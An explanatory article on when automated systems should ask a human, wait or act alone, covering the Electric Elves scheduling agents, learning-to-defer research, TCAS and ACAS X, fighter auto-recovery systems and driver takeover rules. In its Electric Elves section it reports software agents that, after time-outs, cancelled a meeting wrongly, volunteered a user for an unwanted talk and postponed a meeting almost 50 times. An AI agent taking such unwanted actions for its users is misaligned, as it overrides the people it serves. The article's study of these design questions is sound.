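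How the penalty for waiting grows matters more. Suppose it rises steadily, at 0.2 points per second. The expected gain from waiting stays at 0.4 points per second, so the machine should never take the decision back, and it scores 8 by waiting indefinitely. If the penalty is 0.6 points per second, the machine should act at once. Any time limit between these two extremes scores worse than the better of them. With a constant response rate, an operator who has been silent for a minute is as likely to answer in the next second as when the question arrived. If the penalty per second is also constant, the machine has no reason to change its initial choice while the operator remains silent.

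Adding "then the machine decides" to the end of a strategy improves it if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the gain in quality from having the operator decide. This follows from the first of the paper's three lemmas. Losses that accelerate with delay will generally reach such a point. If losses build at a steady rate and the operator's response rate is constant, there is no reason to switch from waiting to letting the machine decide.

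In practice, silence is also evidence that the operator has left the room. Suppose there is initially a 20 per cent chance that nobody is at the desk. After 14 s without an answer, that chance has risen to 50 per cent and the effective response rate has fallen to 0.05 per second. Even a steady loss of 0.2 points per second then justifies taking the decision back from the operator. A designer may therefore want a time limit even if the loss from waiting does not accelerate.

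### Buying time

If the person hasn't answered, a machine can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting longer. An agent can postpone a meeting, and an automated car can slow down or come to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition. Scerri and colleagues model such an action as setting the clock back. The harm already done remains, but further harm builds up as slowly as it did at an earlier moment.

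In the example, suppose the machine can give up 0.5 points to set the clock back to the start if the person hasn't answered after ten seconds, and then asks for ten seconds more. The strategy is H(10)DH(10)A, with the limits now in seconds. Asking again after the reset is worth about 1.5 points more than deciding at once, so each reset gains about 1 point net. The machine resets the clock in 37 per cent of cases, which raises the overall score from 7.5 to 7.8.

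The paper's second lemma states that, in general, buying time is worthwhile if it reduces expected waiting costs by more than the cost of buying it. Scerri and colleagues plotted the value of buying time for one family of cost and response functions and found that it was highest for operators who respond at moderate speed. A very slow operator is unlikely to answer even with the extra time, and a very quick one will answer before much is saved.

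If buying time is worthwhile once, it may seem worthwhile again and again. After another ten seconds without a reply, the machine in the example faces the same choice as before, and if the penalty for delay is unchanged, it would buy time again. In practice, the penalty usually grows with each delay, since people who have accepted one postponement will be annoyed by a third. By the third lemma, any number of time-buying actions is optimal under some combination of penalties, response rates and decision qualities, so no single number is best everywhere.

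### Choosing a strategy while the situation changes

The formula for L uses a fixed response rate, but a person's response rate can change as they move around. A user who is walking back to the office will soon answer faster, so it may be worth waiting another minute even if the chance of a reply in that minute alone would not justify the delay. To plan for such changes, Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard method for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain.

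An MDP lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each other state, and the reward for each step. Here the basic state consists of who has control, whether an answer has arrived, and how much time has passed. The machine can transfer control, wait, or gain time. If it asks or waits, there is a certain probability that the operator answers during the next interval, which ends the process with a reward equal to the quality of the answer. If no answer arrives, the team incurs a waiting penalty for that interval. Gaining time moves the state back to an earlier time but carries its own penalty. An algorithm then calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, repeating this until the values settle. The result is a policy, a table that gives the best action for every state.

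The MDP for meetings also included the user's location and how often the group had postponed the meeting, which made about 2,800 states for each meeting. Its rewards depended on the nuisance of rescheduling, the time of people in the meeting room, the value of the meeting with and without the user, and a penalty for interrupting the user, which was larger on a mobile phone than on a workstation.

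Scerri and colleagues varied these weights to see how the policy would change. As the penalty for rescheduling rose, the number of states in which the policy was to ask the user first rose and then fell. The machine can safely reschedule without asking when the penalty is low, and safely rule rescheduling out when it is very high. The user's judgement is most valuable in between. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced the same pattern for a different reason. When that penalty was high, the machine acted alone because a slow answer from the user would do too much harm, even though its own decisions had become riskier. In urgent work, then, the decisions that most need a person's judgement may also be the ones that leave no time to ask.

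A simple strategy is sometimes enough. In simulations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, whose speed and decision quality were set at random, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. When waiting did very little harm, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, the machine did best to give that decision-maker a short time to respond and then act. Longer sequences of transfers helped mainly between these extremes.

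### Electric Elves

The model came from Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each member of a research group had a software agent named Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user as a speaker. Friday asked its user questions on a workstation or handheld computer. The central question was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but if Friday waited too long for the answer, colleagues would be left sitting in the meeting room.

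The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask and when to act. After asking, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues turned up to meetings that nobody had told them anything about. The developers then added a fixed limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own, in effect using H(5)A for every decision. Performance improved until the system went into continuous use. One Friday agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had expired and it had to choose. Another, also after a time-out, volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule did not include the nuisance to everyone else.

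The model explains these failures fairly well. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If response rates are constant, 63 per cent of answers arrive within five minutes at the workstation but only 8 per cent on the handheld, so with a five-minute limit Friday would have decided for itself in 92 per cent of the handheld cases. That does little harm if Friday's decisions are nearly as good as the user's. But for important meetings, Scerri and colleagues put the user's decisions at roughly ten times the quality of Friday's, and the fixed limit then scores very badly. The almost 50 postponements occurred because Friday treated each delay as minor and never added up their effects.

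A version of Friday based on the MDP instead of the fixed limit ran from June to December 2000. It had ten regular users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of meetings were postponed or cancelled, and Friday made at least half of these changes by itself. It could postpone a meeting at most three times, because its designers had set an infinite penalty for a fourth. None of the earlier disasters recurred, and the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

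The calculated utilities show how much the right strategy depends on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8 and asking before acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting with a passive participant who was away from the department, both scored 14.6, so asking gained nothing. Waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the first case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the second. The size of the last figure matters little because it results from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but an agent clearly should not wait indefinitely for someone who is out of reach.

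The full Markov decision process (MDP) proved unnecessary where conditions hardly varied. The group chose its speakers by auction, and an agent had to decide when to close each auction instead of waiting for better bids or for the group's leader to pick someone. The harm from waiting and the pattern of bids were much the same each time, so three lines of code for "ask, then act" closed the auctions at about the same points as the MDP.

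Users also wanted a say in when Friday would ask them. For instance, they could forbid it to move meetings into the lunch hour or to act alone when they were in the office, so the people affected set the limits of its permission in advance. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong and why, drew lessons from the project about privacy and office social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

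Electric Elves is good evidence that using one fixed time limit for every decision is a mistake. It is weaker evidence for the MDP, because the new version changed several things at once, including the penalty for repeated delays. The developers were also among the users, and they did not compare the MDP with a simpler fix, such as separate limits for the workstation and the handheld. None of the office decisions had to be made within seconds, although the calculation doesn't depend on the unit of time.

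### What the model assumes

The equation for "ask, then act" requires a known response rate. In an office, months of records can supply one, but in a rare emergency there may be no records, and people who answer routine questions in ten seconds may be much slower when something frightening happens. Scerri and colleagues also treat each decision in isolation, and acknowledge that sending one person many decisions lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. When queues are long, as in the queueing examples above, time limits should therefore be shorter and questions fewer. In the example, asking gains 1.5 points when the average answer takes 10 s and 0.5 points when it takes 20 s. If interrupting the operator subtracts 1 point, asking is worthwhile in the first case but not the second.

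The equation also assumes that the machine can decide instantly and reasonably well. The first assumption is fair if the machine works out its fallback action while it waits, though if there is a hard deadline, the limit must also leave time to carry that action out. The second assumption is the more serious problem. If the machine's own decision is worth −20 points instead of 6, the take-back rule gives a limit of 75 s. The operator has almost always answered by then, so the expected score is 6.0, the same as with no limit. A time limit is therefore of little use without a decent fallback action. Friday would have done better to postpone the weekly meeting than to cancel it, because a postponement is a milder mistake and gives the user more time to answer.

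The Electric Elves software also assumed that any answer from a user was correct. Earlier work had often assumed that the user would answer promptly. Scerri and colleagues discuss LookOut, a calendar assistant designed by Eric Horvitz, which chose whether to act, do nothing or open a dialogue based on how likely the user was to want help. When they added a penalty for waiting to their own version of that choice, the best option changed as the penalty grew. A rule designed for an attentive user at a desk may therefore fail where delay is harmful.

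### Learning when to ask

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called "learning to defer", in which a program learns from data which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the program should consult the expert when the expected reduction in error exceeds a consultation fee. This rule does not include time. The fee represents all the drawbacks of asking, and it stays the same however busy the expert is.

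*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) replaces the fixed penalty for asking a person with a queue. It cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. The software first decides whether to keep or remove a post and then whether to send it for review. It sends the post only if the total harm a review could prevent, over the time people will go on viewing the post, outweighs the delay to other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. Fixed thresholds, which moderation systems commonly use, send too many posts when reviewers are overloaded and too few when they are idle. The software acts first and a person may correct it later, an approach that Scerri and colleagues had suggested for reversible actions but did not model.

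Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can pass them to a limited pool of experts. The best policy defers an answer when its probability of being right is below a threshold, which drops as the backlog grows. Their main experiments deducted 1 point for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. In each round, the experts had a 35 per cent chance of finishing a question. With these numbers, the system should never defer an answer that is more than about 69 per cent likely to be right, even when the queue is empty.

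The system doesn't know those probabilities at first, and it learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert reviews it. If it becomes overconfident early, it stops deferring and never receives the corrections that would show its mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come back. They tested this with small language models that answered each question 20 times, using agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. Agreement was a useful guide on two sets of mathematics problems. On medical examination questions, however, one model was right only 79 per cent of the time when all 20 answers agreed, and another only 68 per cent. On those questions, a policy that relied on agreement without adjusting for this had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best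 learning method.

Both queueing models replace the older model's weakest assumption, a known and constant response rate, with a delay that depends on the machine's own requests. They still assume that the human reviewer is always right. Neither puts a time limit on a question once the expert has it, so they help a designer decide whether to ask but not when to stop waiting, which still requires the take-back rule.

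A machine can also keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes one person who divides their attention among several software agents, each missing a piece of information. An agent can submit a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as collecting suppliers' prices. It can also search existing records, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds first. Waiting does less harm when the agent has useful work to do, so under the take-back rule it can give the person longer to answer. Withdrawing a question also shortens the queue for the other agents.

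People's availability and skill also change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the set of available experts differ from one round to the next and gives each expert a separate consultation cost. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets a person's reliability change over time, since tired people make more mistakes. In the take-back rule, fatigue reduces q and probably r too, and both changes shorten the limit. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models people who watch a machine learn a task and step in when it goes wrong. In its model, a focused expert reacts to small errors almost at once, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all. The chance of a response then depends on how bad the situation has become, which a constant response rate cannot capture.

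An operator doesn't have to take over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that leaving a case entirely to the machine or entirely to the person can be worse than combining their information. For example, a program may have a patient's vital signs, while the clinician knows the medical history from talking to the patient. Asking the clinician for the missing fact and entering it into the program can lead to a more accurate decision than either would make alone. A narrow factual question is probably also quicker to answer than a request for a verdict, though the paper's argument is about accuracy, not speed.

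Transfer-of-control strategies are drawing attention again because AI agents now carry out long tasks with real tools. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the autonomous agents research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose them as a basis for deciding when such an agent should act, ask or return control. They add that the models still have to account for uncertain tool results, permissions, people's availability, and whether an action can be undone.

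The take-back rule can easily account for mistakes that can be undone. If the operator in the example could later undo half of the machine's mistakes without penalty, the machine's decision would be worth 8 points instead of 6. The best time limit would fall from 10 s to 5 s, and the expected score would rise from 7.5 to 8.4.

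## Collision avoidance in aircraft: when to advise and when to take over

A time limit helps only if the machine has a good fallback action. The usual fallback is to wait, which may be the worst option when two aircraft are on a collision course. Engineers have dealt with the shortage of time in two ways. On airliners, a computer works out an escape manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. On some fighters, the computer flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

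### How TCAS arrives at its advice

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, trace the US requirement mainly to two collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, which killed 226 people. TCAS works without help from the ground, because it has to catch controllers' mistakes as well as pilots'. It goes through five steps:

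1. Tracking: about once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and successive replies give the closing speed.
2. Traffic alert: TCAS divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest, and makes a similar estimate for altitude. When both times fall below a threshold of 20 to 48 s, depending on altitude, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare, but must not manoeuvre on this alert alone.
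3. Direction: at a second threshold, between 15 and 35 s, TCAS simulates a climb and a descent. Each simulation assumes that the pilot starts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity) to 1,500 ft/min. TCAS picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, except that it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts "enough" at 300 to 700 ft.
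4. Strength: TCAS chooses the gentlest instruction that achieves this separation, which may be only "do not climb".
5. Monitoring: it repeats the calculation every second, and can weaken the instruction, reverse it, or strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min. It assumes that pilots respond to a stronger or reversed instruction within two and a half seconds.

The instruction, called a resolution advisory, concerns only vertical speed. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and follows the advisory by hand. A crew that doesn't respond takes responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft.

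If two aircraft chose their directions separately, both might climb. Therefore, when TCAS on one aircraft selects a climb, it sends the other aircraft a message that rules out climbing, and repeats it every second. The other TCAS checks for such a message before it chooses, and normally takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and then the TCAS on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice, without either pilot having to confirm anything. The message contains only a restriction, so each TCAS still calculates how steeply its own aircraft should climb or descend.

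### What a slow response costs

Suppose that two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 25 s from collision, and TCAS advises one of them to climb. The height that this aircraft gains is

height = v(T − d) − v² / 2a

where T is the time left, d is the pilot's delay, v is the climb rate (1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s) and a is the acceleration (a quarter of g, or about 8 ft/s²). The last term is the 39 ft that the aircraft loses by needing three seconds to reach its full climb rate. After a delay of 5 s, it gains 25 × 20 − 39, or about 460 ft. After 10 s, it gains about 335 ft.

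Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, TCAS gives its instruction about 25 s before the aircraft would be closest and aims for 350 ft of vertical separation. A pilot who starts climbing after 5 s exceeds that separation, but one who takes 10 s falls just short unless the other aircraft descends. If both crews respond after 5 s, the aircraft end up about 920 ft apart.

The same formula shows why airliners can let the pilot fly the manoeuvre. Because the climb is gentle, the aircraft would need 15.6 s to gain 350 ft even with no delay. A five-second delay by the pilot raises this to 20.6 s, so handing the manoeuvre to a computer would save at most five seconds, about a quarter of the total.

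Pilots do not always respond as they do in the simulation. Early monitoring of TCAS in service found that some crews reacted late, did nothing, or went the wrong way. Some increased their vertical speed when they heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", although this always meant to reduce it. Version 7.1 later replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Pilots also disregarded most initial instructions to reverse direction, such as to climb while they were descending. TCAS now often tells two converging aircraft to level off first, which their crews were usually about to do anyway, and gives a stronger instruction only if they don't.

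### Überlingen and the question of priority

On 1 July 2002, two jets equipped with TCAS were converging at night over Überlingen in southern Germany. The systems' coordination messages worked, and TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller while the second crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

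The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and no rule was clear enough about which took priority. The two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions with each other but not with the controller. He could not correct the mistake, because most controllers learn of a TCAS instruction only when a pilot reports it.

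The rules now state explicitly that if a TCAS instruction conflicts with a controller's, the pilot must follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. A crew may decline to follow TCAS only if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. The pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible, and the controller must then not issue a contrary instruction. The controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from others until it returns to its assigned altitude or a new clearance. Giving TCAS priority makes sense because only its instructions are coordinated between both aircraft and updated every second.

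Engineers also changed the software. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and reversing the other crew's instruction from descend to climb, but its logic did not allow this in the circumstances. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the MIT research centre that helped to develop and test TCAS, describes a revision proposed in 2004 after European specialists noticed the weakness. Version 7.1 now detects when two aircraft at nearly the same height are climbing or descending together, and reverses the instruction to one of them. This fixes one dangerous case, but TCAS still chooses its instructions by assuming a single, standard response from the pilot.

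### ACAS X: advice computed in advance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which Lincoln Laboratory developed with the FAA and others to succeed TCAS, replaces that single response with a range of possible ones. Its designers model the encounter as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that Electric Elves used to decide when to ask a user. The model has up to 10 million states, each a combination of the two aircraft's positions and speeds. The actions are the instructions the system can give, including no instruction. A near-collision carries a very large penalty, and each alert, reversal or stronger instruction carries a small one.

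Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of potential collision, where the penalty for each state is known. For each state one step earlier, it calculates a total for every possible action by averaging the penalties of the states that could follow, weighted by their probability, and adding any penalty for alerting. The action with the lowest total becomes the entry for that state, and its total becomes the state's penalty when calculating the step before. This covers every possible path of the two aircraft without listing each path, which would be impossible.

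This calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. It happens before take-off, outside the time budget, so in flight ACAS X only has to look up the answer, which it does once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it estimates how likely each nearby state is and takes all of them into account.

ACAS X stays silent whenever silence has the lowest expected penalty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for an alert. An alert now leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of a near-collision, so its expected penalty is 10 + 5 = 15. If the system waits one second, the aircraft may drift apart and need no alert. If they are still converging, an alert then leaves a 2 per cent chance of a near-collision, and the expected penalty is 10 + 20 = 30. Waiting is better as long as the chance that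 they will still be converging is less than half.

Simplified plots by Kochenderfer and colleagues show two results of this reasoning. When the aircraft are at almost the same height, ACAS X, unlike TCAS, may briefly delay an alert until it is clearer which will pass above, because a wrong first instruction would need reversing. If the model assumes that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the best action in the last five seconds is no alert, since nobody could respond in time. Late alerts become worthwhile once the model allows for faster pilots.

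The timing of alerts also has to allow for pilots who respond slowly. In the climbing example, a designer who assumed a five-second response could delay the alert until 20.6 s before collision and still expect the aircraft to gain 350 ft. If the pilot took ten seconds, it would gain only 225 ft. Alerting everyone five seconds earlier would protect that pilot, but it would also produce more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely. The actual ACAS X model assigns some probability to a wide range of delays, so the optimisation can weigh the danger of slow responses against the harm of unnecessary alerts.

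### How much risk the advice removes

It is hard to tell from accident records how much of the improvement in air safety is due to TCAS. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007) put the rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, a tenfold fall since 1970, and they list better air traffic surveillance among the causes. Engineers therefore rely on simulations of the same encounters with and without a collision avoidance system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

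Kochenderfer and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 100 near-collisions that would happen with no system, about nine happen with TCAS and about five with ACAS X, a reduction of nearly half. The ACAS X they tested was a prototype. Its developers had adjusted it over six rounds using the same sets of encounters they used to assess it, so the gain may look somewhat larger than it would with other encounters.

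ACAS X also issued fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS. About half of the TCAS instructions recorded in the United States came from aircraft that were safely passing 500 ft above or below each other in good visibility. ACAS X issued 56 per cent fewer alerts in these encounters, and 78 per cent fewer where the planned gap was 1,000 ft. But it issued 38 per cent more than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to optimise it did not include them. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, from a computing centre in Massachusetts, lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small drones.

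The number of unnecessary alerts is a good reason to leave the manoeuvre to an airline pilot. If TCAS moved the controls itself, most of its interventions would disturb a safe flight, and some could push the aircraft towards a third aircraft. A pilot who can see the other aircraft can decline the advice.

### Auto GCAS: automation that acts at the last moment

Fighter pilots often fly fast and low, and hard turns can make them lose consciousness. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Magazine, the Air Force had fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, but the accident rate did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to warnings, and the warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them or switched the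 systems off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, and draws a profile of the highest points ahead. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When that path would touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and gives control back to the pilot.

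The calculation uses time because no single altitude suits every dive. The estimates in the table are for an aircraft flying at 390 knots that immediately pulls 5 g with its wings already level. They include no safety margin for the terrain.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Alert pilot starts at | Auto GCAS starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 ft | 220 ft | 80–140 ft |
| 45° | 950 ft | 1,640 ft | 1,060–1,320 ft |
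| 60° | 1,580 ft | 2,430 ft | 1,720–2,030 ft |

A fixed trigger at 1,000 ft would activate too late in the steeper dives and constantly annoy the pilot in the shallow one. Even so, the programme for another fighter, the F-22, chose a preset altitude and kept only the automatic recovery.

The last two columns are based on the developers' criterion for avoiding nuisance activations. They had pilots fly at the ground from many angles and found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 s. If the system took over earlier, it would interfere with deliberate flying, so the developers set it to activate when between 0.25 and 0.8 s of reaction time remains. In the table, the 1.5 s is the time left to begin a recovery. Air Force Magazine describes it as time before impact, but that makes less sense because an aircraft in a 45° dive needs about two seconds' worth of height just to pull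 out.

### Why acting late protects the pilot's authority

A pilot who takes off with Auto GCAS switched on gives it a form of advance permission to take control, and the late trigger keeps that permission very narrow. A pilot's failure to respond in a dive towards the ground is much easier to interpret than silence under a veto rule. If alert pilots pull up with 1.5 s to spare, one who still has not done so at 0.8 s is probably unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in something else, so the system is unlikely to be overriding a deliberate decision.

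Before the system acts, arrow-shaped marks converge on the head-up display and a warning sounds. The pilot also keeps some control during the manoeuvre, and can override the system or pull harder than it does. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to climb. The student then came round and added to the pull.

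Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths of this kind.

The saves are fairly convincing, because the system acts only after an alert pilot would normally have done so. Still, some of these pilots might have recovered unaided. The first pilot saved pulled 7 g, and at 7 g an aircraft in the 45° dive can start its recovery about two-thirds of a second later than at 5 g. An unconscious pilot could not have recovered this way. The National Academies' concern about complacency also seems less applicable here, since few pilots would choose to depend on a violent pull-up with half a second left.

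The F-35 has had the system since 2019. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

### What late action demands of sensors and prediction

In the 45° dive, the aircraft loses about 460 ft of height each second, so the shortest reaction time, 0.25 s, corresponds to about 115 ft. An error of that size in the map or the aircraft's position could use up the whole margin. The software must also predict the recovery path correctly, because there may be no time for a second attempt.

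Unlike a system that avoids the ground, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) has to predict the path of another aircraft, whose pilot may turn at any moment. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way, so they are safer with partial protection that they will accept.

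Auto ACAS is meant for combat training, where the rules typically require aircraft to stay at least 500 ft apart. To avoid activating unnecessarily, it has to start its manoeuvre so late that the aircraft pass closer than that, yet early enough that they don't collide. Acting late makes prediction easier, partly because the aircraft have less time to turn away from their predicted paths. An aircraft that begins a 5 g turn is about 80 ft off its predicted straight path after one second, 320 ft after two and 2,000 ft after five. Auto ACAS looks only 4.5 s ahead, whereas a system that looked far ahead would have to allow for so many possible turns that it would trigger constantly.

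Because the software acts late, it can tolerate little delay in the messages between aircraft. If two fighters approach head-on at 2,000 ft/s, a position a quarter of a second old is wrong by 500 ft, the entire training distance. The software therefore uses the time stamp on each message to move the other aircraft forward along its reported path to the present. It discards messages above a certain age.

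The coordination is also more complicated than the up-or-down message of TCAS. Auto ACAS has nine manoeuvres: seven combinations of a roll and a 5 g pull, a push downwards, and holding the current manoeuvre. Each aircraft considers three at a time and broadcasts the path it would follow for each. Four aircraft can have up to 81 combinations to compare. Each aircraft independently scores the combinations by how far apart they would keep the group, allowing for uncertainty, and the system checks that the results don't conflict.

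Comparing the possible manoeuvres in every processing cycle could make matters worse, because messages take time to arrive and each aircraft would be adapting to choices that the others had already abandoned. Turner and colleagues therefore let the software change its choice of manoeuvre only at intervals. The rest of the time, it updates only the predicted paths.

The software surrounds each aircraft's best escape path with a cone that widens with uncertainty, and starts the manoeuvre when the cones touch. If the cones already overlap, the system does not start a manoeuvre, because the two escape paths may combine badly and cause a collision. This rule follows from putting "do no harm" first, but it means that a late or lost message can leave the pilots without protection. Most manoeuvres last two or three seconds, and the system returns control within 4.5 s.

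In 2017, AFRL successfully flight-tested Auto ICAS, a system that combines air and ground collision avoidance. The test aircraft used a data link unsuitable for regular service. AFRL later reported that the algorithms were ready, but that the aircraft still lacked a link that was fast enough, encrypted and practical to install across the fleet.

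## Automated vehicles: handing back to a driver and asking a remote assistant

Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot who is already flying and returns it within seconds. A self-driving car has to give control to someone who may not have looked at the road for half an hour. If someone is in the driver's seat, the car can prompt them to resume driving. A driverless car can instead send a question to a remote assistant, who answers from an office while the car's software remains responsible for the driving.

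### The request to take over

UN Regulation 157 sets the timing of handovers for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. The original version, in force since 2021, allowed this only up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The regulation's introduction, which the automotive data service MarkLines reproduces, requires the active system to manage every situation, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time.

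A handover has five steps:

1. Detection: the car recognises that it will have to stop driving itself. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to come to a standstill before that point if nobody responds. If the reason is unexpected, it must ask at once.
2. Request: the car signals to the driver to take over and shuts off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens.
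3. Escalation: after 4 s at the latest, the signal becomes more insistent.
4. Answer: the driver steers, brakes or accelerates. Merely taking hold of the wheel counts only if the system also finds that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.
5. Fallback: if the driver has not responded, the car stops itself, starting no sooner than 10 s after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and normally slows at no more than 4 m/s².

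The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so the request is not meant for emergencies. After a severe fault, the car may start to stop without waiting. In the notation of transfer-of-control strategies, the rule is roughly H(10)A, where A is a controlled stop.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to ask the driver to take over at least 524 m before the end of a stretch where automated driving is permitted. A map can provide that much warning, but sensors often can't. If an obstacle comes into view 200 m ahead, the car reaches it in 5.5 s and has to deal with it without the driver's help.

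The system also checks whether the driver could respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, body movement or use of the controls, have shown otherwise in the last 30 s. It then warns the driver for up to 15 s before asking them to take over. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car could therefore travel for 55 s, or 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to slow down, which is acceptable only because the software can still drive.

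### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Take-over time generally runs from the request to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or turning the wheel. The averages ranged from 0.7 to about 20 s, with an overall mean of 2.7 s. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request included sound or vibration. They responded later if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another visual task. When the average was longer, times also varied more between drivers, so a designer who expects the average to rise by one second should allow for a larger increase in the slowest times.

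The 2.7 s mean is a poor guide to how much time drivers need, because many experiments put an obstacle a few seconds ahead, which forces a quick response. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to take over with no hazard or deadline. The median was about 4.5 s, or 6 s if they had been reading, and individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s. Some of these drivers could probably have taken over faster, but a few would have missed a ten-second limit.

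These figures measure the driver's first action, but awareness takes longer to return. In *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) tracked distracted drivers in a simulator after a request to take over. It took 7 to 8 s for 90 per cent of them to switch off the automation, but 12 to 15 s for the same share to glance at the mirror and the speedometer. At 130 km/h, a five-second gap between the two means driving 180 m without knowing what is behind or alongside.

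Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured awareness more directly in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes of 1 to 20 s and then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. The placements stopped improving after 7 to 12 s of viewing, but judgements of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 s. The viewers had nothing else to do and knew there would be a test, so a driver who has just put down a phone may well need longer.

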